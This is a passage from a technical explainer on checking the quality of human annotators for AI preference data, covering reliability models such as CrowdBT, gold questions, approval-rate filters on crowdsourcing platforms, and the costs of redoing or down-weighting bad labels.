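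Here s_i and s_j are the scores of the two items, σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and η_k is the probability that annotator k agrees with the true preference. If item i scores two points higher than item j, a perfect annotator (η = 1) picks it 88% of the time, and one with η = 0.9 picks it 80% of the time. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so the annotator's choices don't affect the ranking. At η = 0 the annotator is reliably wrong, and the method reverses the choices.

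As with Dawid–Skene, the calculation alternates between finding the best item scores for the current values of η and finding the best values of η for those scores. It usually starts by treating all annotators as perfect, which works if most of them are good. In a simulation with 4,000 comparisons and an average η of 0.67, CrowdBT put 87% of item pairs in the right order, compared with 80% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

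When the average η was 0.33, meaning that most annotators were usually wrong, CrowdBT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly. It followed the majority and so largely reversed the ranking. Estimating each annotator's starting η from five gold questions raised the figure to 90%. Five questions were far too few to measure an annotator's reliability accurately, but they were enough to establish the ranking's correct direction.

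The improvement on real data was smaller. In that test, 624 crowd workers compared pairs drawn from 491 documents and said which was harder to read. CrowdBT agreed with the experts' ordering on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. It also rated about half of the workers as perfect. Many of those ratings were probably due partly to luck, because the workers had made only about 20 comparisons each on average and this version of the method didn't shrink their scores. A second version, which updates after every answer, does shrink scores because it starts each worker with a prior estimate.

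In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer alternative to CrowdBT in which the annotator's reliability β multiplies the difference between the scores: P = σ(β × (s_i − s_j)). Under CrowdBT, a weak annotator gets even the most obvious pairs wrong at a fixed rate. The newer model makes errors rarer as the difference grows, which seems more realistic for someone who is trying but not very skilled.

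On 250,249 judgments of which of two photographed people was older, the new method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove bad workers, which left little room for improvement. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workforce, the methods that estimate reliability stayed much more accurate than those that treat all workers alike. This suggests that weighting annotators by reliability is mainly a substitute for screening them, and adds little once a developer has screened them well.

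These methods are also harder to apply to language models in practice. Each document in the reading study appeared in about 50 comparisons, so its score could be estimated separately from the annotators' reliability. In typical preference data, each pair of responses appears only once. A reward model would have to supply the scores by learning from similar responses to other prompts, and it would need to be trained together with the estimates of reliability. Shejole and colleagues leave a version for language models to future work.

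### When there is no single right answer

Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label, and CrowdBT assumes that one set of scores holds for everybody. CrowdBT penalizes disagreement less when two items have nearly equal scores, because in its model even perfect annotators would split about evenly on them. But someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones will get a low η, just like someone who is often wrong, so these reliability estimates can penalize minority views.

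A single number also can't describe a habit unrelated to quality. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that CrowdBT can't detect workers who are influenced by an item's position on the screen. Its own model assumes that each worker judges some pairs on merit and the rest on irrelevant features such as position. The developer has to list these features in advance. Screen position is easy to classify as irrelevant, but response length is harder because some annotators favour long answers out of laziness and others because they want the detail.

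### Checking annotators against an expert or themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that preference comparisons often have no true answer, and ask how many checks it takes to tell whether an annotator is paying attention. In their model, the annotator reads a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks a response at random. An annotator who never reads carefully therefore has an η of 0, not 0.5 as in CrowdBT. They treat a careful annotator's choice as a random draw from the population's preferences, so if 75% of people prefer response A, the annotator has a 75% chance of choosing it.

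One way to check is to have an expert label the same items. The chance that the two agree is

P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), p is the share of people who prefer the first response, and q is the chance that the expert does. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on every item and the expert always picks the more popular response. Then c is 0.5. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 75% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 70% of the time. Telling these two apart, with at most a 10% chance of error either way, takes about 520 checked items. If the expert's choices also split 75 to 25, it takes about 2,500.

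Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the theoretical minimum number of checks per annotator for four real datasets, generously assuming that the checker knows the population's preferences exactly. The minimum was still 100 to 500 for three of the datasets, but it was far lower for the fourth because most of its pairs had a clear winner. They observe that a company able to pay experts for that much checking might as well pay them to do the annotation.

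Their alternative is to show annotators some items twice and measure self-consistency:

P(same answer) = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

Here δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If δ is 0.02, an annotator who is always careful repeats their choice 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items repeats it 89% of the time. About 35 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart. This check doesn't require an expert, and it works even if the annotator's taste is unusual.

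The advantage depends heavily on δ. Careful people may well change their minds about close calls, and if they do so on 15% of repeats, the number of items required rises from 35 to about 200. Even 35 items would add 70% to the bill for a small job like the invented batch, where each annotator labels 50 comparisons.

The model also assumes that inattentive people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one will be perfectly consistent, as will someone who misunderstands the instructions the same way both times. Annotators who recognize a repeated item can copy their first answer. Repeated items are therefore good for catching random clicking but not systematic errors.

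### Paying for effort that nobody can see

So far η has been a fixed trait, but annotators can choose how hard to work, and their choice may depend on how they are checked and paid. Liu, Wang and colleagues study this with a principal–agent model from economics. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then picks the effort level η that best balances pay against work. The company sees only the results of n checks, not η.

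The annotator's benefit is G(w) − E(η), where w is the payment, G(w) is how much the annotator values it and E(η) is the burden of the effort. The company's benefit is μ(η) − w, where μ(η) is the value of labels of that quality. Ideally, the company would observe η directly and pay for it. The analysis measures how far the company falls short of this ideal and how quickly the shortfall shrinks as n grows.

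When n is large, the shortfall under a bonus scheme, which pays a fixed extra sum to anyone who passes enough checks, is proportional to 1/√(I × n × log n). If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the shortfall is proportional to 1/(I × n), and no other payment rule makes it shrink faster. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with a bonus and four with proportional pay.

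The Fisher information, I, measures how much information one check gives about η. It equals c² / (1 − c²η²) for both kinds of check, where η is the level the company wants and c is replaced by 1 − δ for repeated items. If the company wants an η of 0.9, I is 0.31 for the expert in the example above and 4.3 for repeated items with δ at 0.02. One repeated item therefore gives about as much information as 14 expert checks.

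Adding checks improves the bonus scheme only slowly because annotators adjust their effort in response. If their effort were fixed, more checks would very quickly establish who deserved the bonus. But as the checks become more precise, annotators can work a little less and still expect to pass. They end up just above the threshold, where some miss the bonus through bad luck. People dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. In theory, a single check would be enough for an annotator who didn't mind risk.

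### Choosing gold questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the bonus analysis to a wider class of checks. The annotator's effort, θ, can now be the quality of a written answer as well as the care taken over comparisons. The company estimates θ from the answers to n gold questions. If the estimate is high enough, the annotator passes (Ψ = 1) and receives the bonus; otherwise Ψ = 0.

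Their main result is that, if the payment rule leads the annotator to choose the effort the company wants, the variance of Ψ is of order 1/√(n log n). This variance is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of failing, so it measures how much passing still depends on luck. The company's shortfall shrinks at the same rate. This rate does not measure how fast labels improve or how fast bad annotators get caught.

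They also conclude that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. This advice follows more from the model's assumptions than from the rate. The model describes all annotators with one pattern of behaviour, which fails if thoughtful people disagree about a gold question. It also assumes that people work equally hard on gold questions and other items, which fails if they can spot the gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, since annotators can more easily recognize and share a small set.

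One method of finding test questions is to rank comparisons by how sure a reward model is of the winner and take those at the top. Experts can then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. These questions are easy by design, so they show whether an annotator is reading but not whether that person can judge a hard case. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, some of its most certain choices may be wrong.

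The experiment tested whether gold questions that look ordinary work better than obvious ones. Ninety people hired through Prolific each compared nine pairs of responses and picked the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, which looked like all the others for 45 people. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the attention checks. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy.

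When the two gold questions looked ordinary, people who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. When the gold questions were obvious, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Because the gap was larger with ordinary-looking questions (11.1 percentage points versus 7.0), the researchers conclude that they are better at identifying good annotators.

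That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by about four points, which is less than a third of one question per person. The standard error of that difference would be about five points even if half of each group had failed the gold questions, the split that would give the most precise comparison. The experiment also had no group without gold questions, so it can't show whether the questions made anyone work harder.

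### Estimating the attention of ordinary users

Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. They can't easily slip in gold questions, because users write their own prompts, and few users would answer the same question twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes generating the two responses with different models, one of them stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often than chance:

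P(user j picks the stronger model) = ½ + η_j × (μ − ½)

Here η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1, and μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if every user were fully attentive. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 37 times out of 50 on average, and one with an η of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users and combines that estimate with each user's choices, which again shrinks the individual scores.

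The company has to learn μ from another source, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with η at 0.2 and μ at 1. The proposal is to have engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples. The main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a user who mostly asks about a subject on which the weaker model is just as good will look careless even if they read closely.

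The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and coin tosses decided the careless ones. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their choices. Its win rate against the untrained version was one to six percentage points higher than when they trained on everyone's choices. Stricter filtering helped when more users were careless, but past some point the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality. Filtering made no difference when both responses in a comparison came from the same model. Real users who click carelessly may not do so at random, so the simulation can't show how well the method would work on them.

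### When a record goes stale

In their basic form, all of these models assign each annotator a single, constant level of reliability. *Users as Annotators* acknowledges that attention may depend on the prompt, for example because people read long responses less closely. Skill also varies between tasks. An annotator with an excellent record on tone may know nothing about safe doses of paracetamol, and a platform's approval rate combines results from every kind of task a worker has done.

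A long record can also hide a sudden change in accuracy. Suppose that before the developer rewrote the instructions, an annotator got 190 of 200 checked items right, and afterwards got 14 of the first 20 right. The combined score of 93% looks fine. But someone who was still right 95% of the time would get 14 or fewer of 20 items right only about once in 3,000 tries.

Discarding the old record would leave the developer with 20 items, too few for a reliable score. The developer can instead combine both records with the shrinkage formula, using the annotator's old score in place of the group average. If the 200 old items count as ten, the new estimate is 78%. The right discount depends on how similar the old and new tasks are, and a developer who has changed tasks before can check how well the old scores predicted the new ones.

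Scores can also fall when the annotators haven't changed. As a language model improves, the two responses it writes may become harder to tell apart. Suppose the expert always picks the more popular response, and the population's split on a typical pair narrows from 75–25 to 60–40. A perfectly careful annotator's agreement with the expert then drops from 75% to 60%, and a developer with a fixed cut-off of 70% would exclude most of its careful annotators. Comparing each person with colleagues who labelled the same batch avoids this mistake.

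## Experiments on whether a worker's record predicts quality

A platform calculates each worker's approval rate automatically, so developers can filter by it for free. Researchers have tested such filters mainly on Mechanical Turk, where a good record seems to have predicted quality much better in 2014 than ten years later.

### The case for a 95% approval rate

In 2014, three researchers published two experiments on whether a good approval rate could replace attention checks. In the first, 694 US workers filled in a personality survey. Of these, 458 had approval rates above 95%, the platform's default cutoff, and 236 had lower rates. About 70% of each group also received three attention checks, one of which asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

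Only 2.6% of the workers above the cutoff failed a check, compared with 33.9% of those below it. Workers above the cutoff also answered related questions more consistently. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, their internal consistency was 0.95 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.87 for the others. Adding checks made no measurable difference to the data from workers above the cutoff. The researchers concluded that a good reputation was enough to ensure high-quality data.

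This conclusion omits that a 95% rule would also have excluded workers who passed every check. They made up two thirds of the workers below the cutoff, and on two of the three questionnaires they were as consistent as workers above it.

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted workers with approval rates below 90%, but they found only about 30 in ten days, even after raising the pay. So they compared two groups with approval rates above 95%, workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and workers who had completed fewer than 100. They also wrote new attention checks, in case workers had learned to recognize the old ones. This time 20% of the experienced workers and 29% of the newer ones failed at least one check.

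Those failure rates cast doubt on the claim that reputation is sufficient. On two of the three questionnaires, people who passed the new checks were also slightly more consistent than people who failed them. The experiments show that approval rates were informative in 2014, but a developer who relied on them alone would have let in many people who skipped instructions.

### Stricter thresholds and what they cost workers

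*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) tested whether workers' records predict quality in annotation work rather than surveys. Workers were divided into 15 groups of about 15 people by approval rate (three bands, from 97% upwards) and number of approved tasks (five bands). One task was to mark every mention of two people or things in a 244-word text, which is part of coreference resolution. The other was to rate how positive or negative sentences were.

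On the coreference task, fewer than 25% of workers with approval rates below 99% met Kummerfeld's standard. Workers below 99% also did consistently worse on the sentiment task. All of these workers would have passed the 95% filter from 2014.

The effect of experience depended on the task. Among workers with approval rates of at least 99%, those with more approved tasks did better on coreference. The least and most experienced workers did better on sentiment than those in between. Kummerfeld concludes that developers who want a minimum number of approved tasks can set it at 2,500 without much loss of quality.

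The evidence for that number is weak because the groups were small. If nine of 15 people reach a standard, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true rate runs from 32% to 84%. Even if workers with 2,500 to 5,000 tasks were much worse than those with more, the experiment could easily have missed it. The evidence on approval rates is stronger because it combines ten groups with about 140 people on the coreference task, and the same pattern appears in the second task.

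Some of the benefit of a good record may come from workers choosing their tasks well. In the coreference task, 657 people opened the task and left without submitting it, three times as many as completed it. More of them came from the groups that scored best. Kummerfeld takes this as a sign that workers were ruling themselves out. A labelling company that assigns work to its annotators might not see the same benefit.

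A follow-up tested 92 workers who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. This filter was useful, but only 65% of the workers reached the coreference standard.

Requiring a long record also makes workers do a lot of badly paid work to build one, which Kummerfeld calls qualification labour. Guides and forum posts often recommended a minimum of 5,000 approved tasks, and workers who discussed it on Reddit took a median of 2.25 months to reach that number. At 20 hours a week, that is almost 200 hours, though the paper's abstract calls it full-time work, which would make it nearer 400. At Mechanical Turk's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 in 200 hours, compared with $2,400 at the $12 an hour that Kummerfeld aimed to pay.

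### Why nearly everyone had a good record

An approval rate can separate good workers from bad ones only if requesters reject bad work, and they seldom did. In *A panel for lemons*, Matherly (2019) studied 1,875 workers and found that requesters' evaluations were positively biased. Workers' records therefore looked much the same except at the very top, and Matherly advises requiring an approval rate of 99% instead of 95%.

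*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from CloudResearch, a company that helped researchers recruit on Mechanical Turk. Researchers had rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and 49% of researchers had never rejected any. By comparison, studies of survey quality most often find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor.

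Suppose 10% of submissions are poor and requesters reject only poor ones. If they reject 0.5% of all submissions, they reject one poor submission in 20. A worker who did only poor work would then have an average approval rate of 95%, which is the usual cutoff.

A 99% threshold would exclude nearly all such workers if their rejections were random. But workers can choose whom to work for, so careless workers could protect their records by sticking to requesters who approve everything. In a survey of MTurk workers by Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 36% said a requester's approval rate influenced whether they started a task.

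Academic requesters were especially lenient, often for good reasons. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* notes that researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who completes a study, whatever the quality of the data. This expectation protected workers from unfair treatment, but it also discouraged rejections, which made workers' records less informative.

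Strict thresholds also disadvantage new workers. Someone with 100 completed tasks falls below a 99% approval rate if two are rejected. If requesters unfairly reject 0.5% of a careful worker's submissions, the worker has a 9% chance of being below 99% after 100 tasks, but only about a 1% chance after 1,000. Huang and colleagues asked workers what requirement would be reasonable, and they recommend the median answer, 98%. Their own survey required 97% and at least 100 approved tasks, but they still discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

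Amazon also gave some workers a "Masters" label for good performance and charged requesters extra to hire only them. Two studies of this label seem to conflict. *Master Turkers* (Trenge and Griffith, 2024) found that Masters answered a self-esteem questionnaire much less consistently than other workers, with an internal consistency of 0.34 against 0.76. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found that Masters almost never missed an attention check.

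The difference probably comes from how the studies identified Masters. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited them with Amazon's own filter, whereas Trenge and Griffith asked people whether they had the label. Almost half of those who said yes had used the platform for less than a year. Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon hadn't awarded the label since 2019, so many of these answers were probably false. People also misreported their records in the first 2014 experiment, where 36% of the workers below the 95% cutoff claimed to be above it. Developers should therefore get records from the platform and not from the candidates. By then, though, requiring even the real label excluded everyone who had joined after Amazon stopped awarding it.

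### Later tests and comparisons of platforms

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, retested the 2014 advice with a survey containing 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, so answers to the two should correlate negatively. Kay surveyed 600 Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval rates above 95%, 400 Mechanical Turk workers recruited without any filter, and 100 people each from Prolific and Connect, a newer platform run by CloudResearch.

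The table shows the number of pairs with a statistically significant correlation, positive or negative. The last two rows exclude people who answered too fast, gave the same answer many times in a row, or missed at least two of four attention checks.

| Sample | People | Negative, as expected | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 of 27 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk, no filter | 400 | 0 | 26 of 27 |
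| Mechanical Turk, good record | 600 | 0 | 26 of 27 |
| No filter, after checks | 211 | 0 | 18 of 27 |
| Good record, after checks | 232 | 1 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

A good record made almost no difference to these counts. Workers with good records failed the checks more often than unfiltered workers (61% versus 47%), but Kay surveyed the two groups seven months apart.

The correlations make individual Mechanical Turk workers look worse than they were. About 43% of those with good records tended to give similar answers to opposite statements, compared with about 1% of people on Connect and nobody on Prolific. More than half of the Mechanical Turk workers were therefore answering in roughly the right direction, but the others outweighed them in the correlations. Kay tested only the 95% threshold, so the study doesn't show how workers who met a 99% threshold would have done.

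Hauser and colleagues nearly made that comparison. They recruited a group of workers with approval rates of at least 99% and 1,000 completed tasks, but didn't interpret the group's results, partly because the platform had fewer than 3,500 such workers. A developer who needed thousands of annotators could not have relied on this filter even if it worked well.

One study compared the usual filter, a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks, with CloudResearch's own vetting. CloudResearch had sorted about 165,000 workers into approved and blocked groups, using test questions, technical signals such as location, and researchers' private lists of people they didn't want back. Researchers can add someone to these lists without refusing to pay them, which avoids the main weakness of approval rates. On average, approved workers passed 3.9 of four attention checks, workers recruited with the usual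 filter passed 3.4, and blocked workers passed 3.0. The study also asked workers how much they would pay for a soda. Implausible prices came from 3% of approved workers, 19% of those recruited with the usual filter, and 36% of blocked workers.

CloudResearch had a commercial interest in this result and employed some of the study's authors. Such interests are common in this field. *In Crowd Veritas (2025)* describes a comparison of five platforms in which only Prolific gave high-quality data on every measure in both studies. Researchers from Prolific ran the comparison with CloudResearch's recommended filters turned off. CloudResearch repeated the test with the filters on and got better data. In a published reply, it also objected that the comparison hadn't used Mechanical Turk's reputation filters, though Kay's results suggest that a 95% filter would have made little difference.

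Studies without an obvious commercial interest also favour Prolific over Mechanical Turk. One comparison of about 700 people rated the data from 43% of Prolific participants and 10% of Mechanical Turk participants as high quality. *A Penny for Your Prompts (2026)* required workers on both platforms to be in the US and have an approval rate above 98%. Its detection methods flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using language models to answer a short survey. With about 50 people per platform, these percentages are rough, but chance can't explain such a large gap, so the same approval rate clearly didn't indicate the same quality of work on both platforms.

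At least one study is a counterexample. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms (2025)* had people rate video quality and repeated each test five times with new participants. Results were similarly reproducible on both platforms. But its Mechanical Turk workers had already been vetted in an earlier study, and the test compared average ratings, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out, which can't happen in preference data with one label per comparison.

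Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* that the platform matters less than the work researchers put into designing a study. The video study fits this view, since careful vetting produced usable data on a platform that Kay recommends avoiding. But good vetting takes time and money, and a developer may find it cheaper to start with a better pool of people.

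### Paid trial tasks

A developer can choose candidates by their record on other people's tasks or pay them to try the real one. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used both methods to find people to judge text summaries. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers with at least a 99% approval rate and more than 1,000 approved tasks.

Candidates read instructions and examples, then judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original text. They could make at most one mistake in these 18 judgments and had to pass an attention check. Despite their excellent records, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check, and only 26 passed the whole test. These 26 could then do about an hour of further judging. The 12 who finished it, 6% of the original 200, joined the final list.

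Like other short tests, this one must have excluded many good candidates, because someone who gets each judgment right 90% of the time would fail it about 55% of the time. The hour of extra work measured stamina and willingness more than accuracy, since candidates only had to complete it.

Eight of the remaining workers completed a further task, comparing summaries with a reference text, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53. For 276 workers who hadn't gone through the trial, it was 0.08, barely better than chance. Those 276 had only needed to meet the basic requirements, so even a 99% approval rate seems to have been nearly useless without the trial.

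Agreement doesn't show that the selected workers were right. On 50 randomly chosen questions, their scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.03, though the confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65. The experts' scores weren't simply random, since they correlated with GPT-4's at 0.83. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not select for correctness and suggest adding a separate check for it.

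The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 people selected. But the qualification test paid only about $2 an hour, and the longer task $7.50. At $12 an hour, wages alone would have been about $126 each. A trial that few workers pass can therefore become another form of qualification labour unless the developer pays properly for it.

Kummerfeld's preferred alternative to long records is controlled crowdsourcing. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019) used it for a difficult language task, in which annotators wrote questions and answers about each verb in a sentence, such as who did something, to whom and why. The researchers opened a first round to everyone and invited people who did reasonably well to train. Trainees then annotated two sets of 15 verbs and received detailed feedback by email after each. The researchers kept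 11 of the 30 trainees, or 37%. The overall pass rate must be lower, but they don't report how many people took part in the open round.

Training took about two paid hours per person and half an hour of the trainer's time, or about five and a half paid hours and nearly an hour and a half of the trainer's time for each annotator kept. The trained annotators found 96% of the correct answers, compared with 71% for untrained workers in an earlier dataset. The share of annotations that were correct was about the same (88% for trained annotators and 86% for untrained workers).

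Selection and training can't account for all of this gain. In the new project, two people annotated each verb independently and a third combined their work. In the earlier project, only one person wrote the questions, and the others could reject bad questions but not add missing ones. The new process alone would have helped annotators find more answers.

In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues also measured the effect on trained models. Workers needed a minimum approval rate and had to complete an interactive tutorial and answer most of five gold questions correctly. More gold questions followed during the work, and anyone who fell below 80% on the last ten had to stop. These workers relabeled 10,000 sentences from an earlier crowdsourcing project. The new labels had an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the old ones. F1 ranges from 0 to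 1 and accounts for both missed and wrong labels.

A model trained only on the new labels scored 0.40, compared with 0.31 for one trained on the old labels. When the researchers added each set of labels to 700,000 automatically labelled examples, the gap shrank to 0.47 against 0.43, which suggests that better labels matter less when they are a small part of the training data. This is close to the comparison that the feedback projects never made. But the tutorial taught the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, and the researchers kept only sentences on which two workers agreed. The improvement therefore came from several measures together, and the experiment can't show how much was due to choosing better people.

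Liu, Soderland and colleagues also report that workers who began with high accuracy stayed accurate, so the researchers reduced the number of gold questions over time. They base this on their experience and give no figures.

### From short tasks to long model responses

None of these experiments asked people to compare two long chatbot responses. For that task, failing a check probably predicts bad work better than passing one predicts good work. Someone who agrees both that they talk a lot and that they rarely talk is unlikely to read two pages of medical advice closely, but someone who passes every attention check may still not know how much paracetamol is safe.

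Judging long responses also takes sustained effort, which a five-minute survey doesn't measure. In Zhang and colleagues' project, fewer than half of the people who passed the test finished an hour of judging. Developers would learn more about whether a worker can sustain that effort from a trial with a few full-length comparisons than from an approval rate earned on surveys. But when comparisons have no right answer, a trial that rewards agreement may select people for sharing the researchers' taste.

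Mechanical Turk's closure makes its approval thresholds obsolete, but approval rates on Prolific have a similar weakness, because Prolific's rules also protect honest but inaccurate work from rejection. The good results from Prolific may therefore come more from how the platform vets participants than from any approval threshold, and Kay doesn't mention using one there.

Labelling companies may keep better records on workers, because their reviewers read some of the work. A developer could test whether those records predict performance on a new project, but only by also hiring some people whose records fall below the usual cutoff.

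## Redoing rejected work, dropping it, or labelling more items

After a failed check, a developer has to decide what to do with the bad labels. In the invented batch, the developer paid replacements $60 to redo the 100 comparisons from the two hurried annotators. The developer could instead have deleted those labels, corrected them in-house, had the same two people redo them, or given them less weight in training.

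### Options for 100 bad labels

About 40 of the 100 labels are wrong. Deleting all 100 costs nothing and leaves 900 comparisons, of which 45 are wrong. Having replacements redo them for $60 leaves 1,000 comparisons, of which about 50 are wrong. The error rate is 5% either way, but the extra data may still be worth the money. For example, if the two annotators had received all the questions about medicine, deleting their labels would leave the reward model with no training data on that subject.

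The reviewer has already checked 50 of the 100 labels, so correcting the other 50 in-house would take two and a half hours. Doing so makes the most sense when the reviewer knows more about the subject than any available replacement.

Returning work to the same annotators makes sense when they misunderstood the instructions, but it seems wise to hide their first answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of chatbot responses and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the page asking for the explanation showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which said Lucifer was a planet. An annotator asked to justify an old label may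 therefore defend it even if it was a mistake. Because people can explain choices they never made, written justifications are also a weaker check on the quality of labels.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) gives a way to keep doubtful labels. If an annotator who is right 60% of the time picks A, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the method trains the model on a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, whose effects largely cancel out. As a rough rule for random errors, a label's value in training is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is the annotator's accuracy. That gives 0.04 for an accuracy of 60% and 0.81 for 95%, so the 100 hurried labels are worth about as much as five careful ones.

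Down-weighting the hurried labels is therefore almost the same as deleting them. Down-weighting makes more sense for an annotator who is right 80% of the time, whose labels are worth a little under half as much as careful ones. Reversing the hurried labels would do harm, because 60 of the 100 would then be wrong.

### The error rate after redoing whole batches

Some developers may find it simpler to have every rejected batch redone in full. The expected error rate of the final data is then

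P × p × (N − n) / N + (1 − P) × r

where P is the chance that the audit accepts the batch, p is the original error rate, N is the size of the batch, n is the size of the audit sample and r is the error rate of redone work. The first part covers accepted batches, in which the reviewer corrects the errors found in the sample and the rest stay. The second part covers rejected batches, and assumes that redone work goes into the dataset without another audit. (If a batch contains a fixed number of errors, the formula gives a slightly low answer, because samples that pass tend to contain fewer errors than average.)

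The table applies the formula to the rule from the invented batch, which is to read 100 of the 1,000 items and accept the batch if they contain no more than five errors.

| Original error rate | Chance of acceptance | Final rate if r = 2% | Final rate if r = 5% | Final rate if redone work is no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 62% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 8% | 17% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
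| 10% | 5% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% |

The quality of redone work matters more than the strictness of the audit. If the same kind of annotator redoes the work under the same instructions, a batch with 10% errors still has about 10% afterwards, and the developer has paid for it twice. If the error rate of redone work, r, is 2% or 5%, batches that start with 10% errors end up with slightly fewer errors than batches that start with 8%, because fewer of the 10% batches pass the audit without being redone.

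Redoing batches that are about as good as the replacement work wastes money. A batch with 5% errors fails 38% of the time, so the developer spends an average of $230 on redoing it. If r is also 5%, the final error rate falls only to 4.7%, entirely because errors found in accepted samples are corrected. A batch with 3% errors that fails by chance will get worse if redone.

### Sending a batch back without fixing it

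Suppose a labelling company corrects only the nine wrong labels that the reviewer marked and sends the hypothetical batch back with 76 wrong labels still in it. The batch will certainly pass if the reviewer rereads the same 100 items, but it has about a 21% chance of passing if the reviewer draws a new random sample.

A supplier who can keep resubmitting an unchanged batch will eventually get it accepted. If each audit has a 20% chance of accepting the batch, it has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one of three audits and an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten. Each audit takes the reviewer five hours, while resubmitting takes the supplier almost no effort.

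Limiting the risk over three tries to 20% would require each audit to accept the bad batch at most 7% of the time. In this example, the developer would have to lower the limit from five errors to three. But about three quarters of batches with 5% errors would then fail too, so a stricter limit is expensive.

It's better to check whether anything has changed. The draft Chinese annotation standard requires developers to log both versions of every corrected item, and such a log would show that the supplier had altered only nine labels. If the batch is essentially the same, the developer can also combine the audits instead of relying on the lucky second sample. Nine errors in the first 100 items and five in the next 100 make 14 in 200, or 7%.

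### One label for each item or several

Redoing work uses money that could pay for new items. The same choice arises before any check fails, when a developer decides how many people should judge each item. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and the budget covers 3,000 judgments. The developer can label 3,000 items once, with 80% of the labels correct. Or three people can judge each of 1,000 items and the developer can take the majority vote, which is right

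0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time, if their mistakes are independent. With five votes on each of 600 items, accuracy rises to 94.2%.

By the rough rule for the value of a label, the 3,000 single labels are worth 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080 perfect ones, and the 1,000 majority votes are worth about 627. Taking a majority discards information, since a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote.

But this assumes that new items are free. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, were among the first to study the choice systematically. They simulated annotators of different accuracies on 12 datasets with known answers, and trained decision trees on the resulting labels. They found that when labels were noisy, relabelling items could beat labelling new ones even if new items cost nothing, and the advantage became considerable once new items had a cost.

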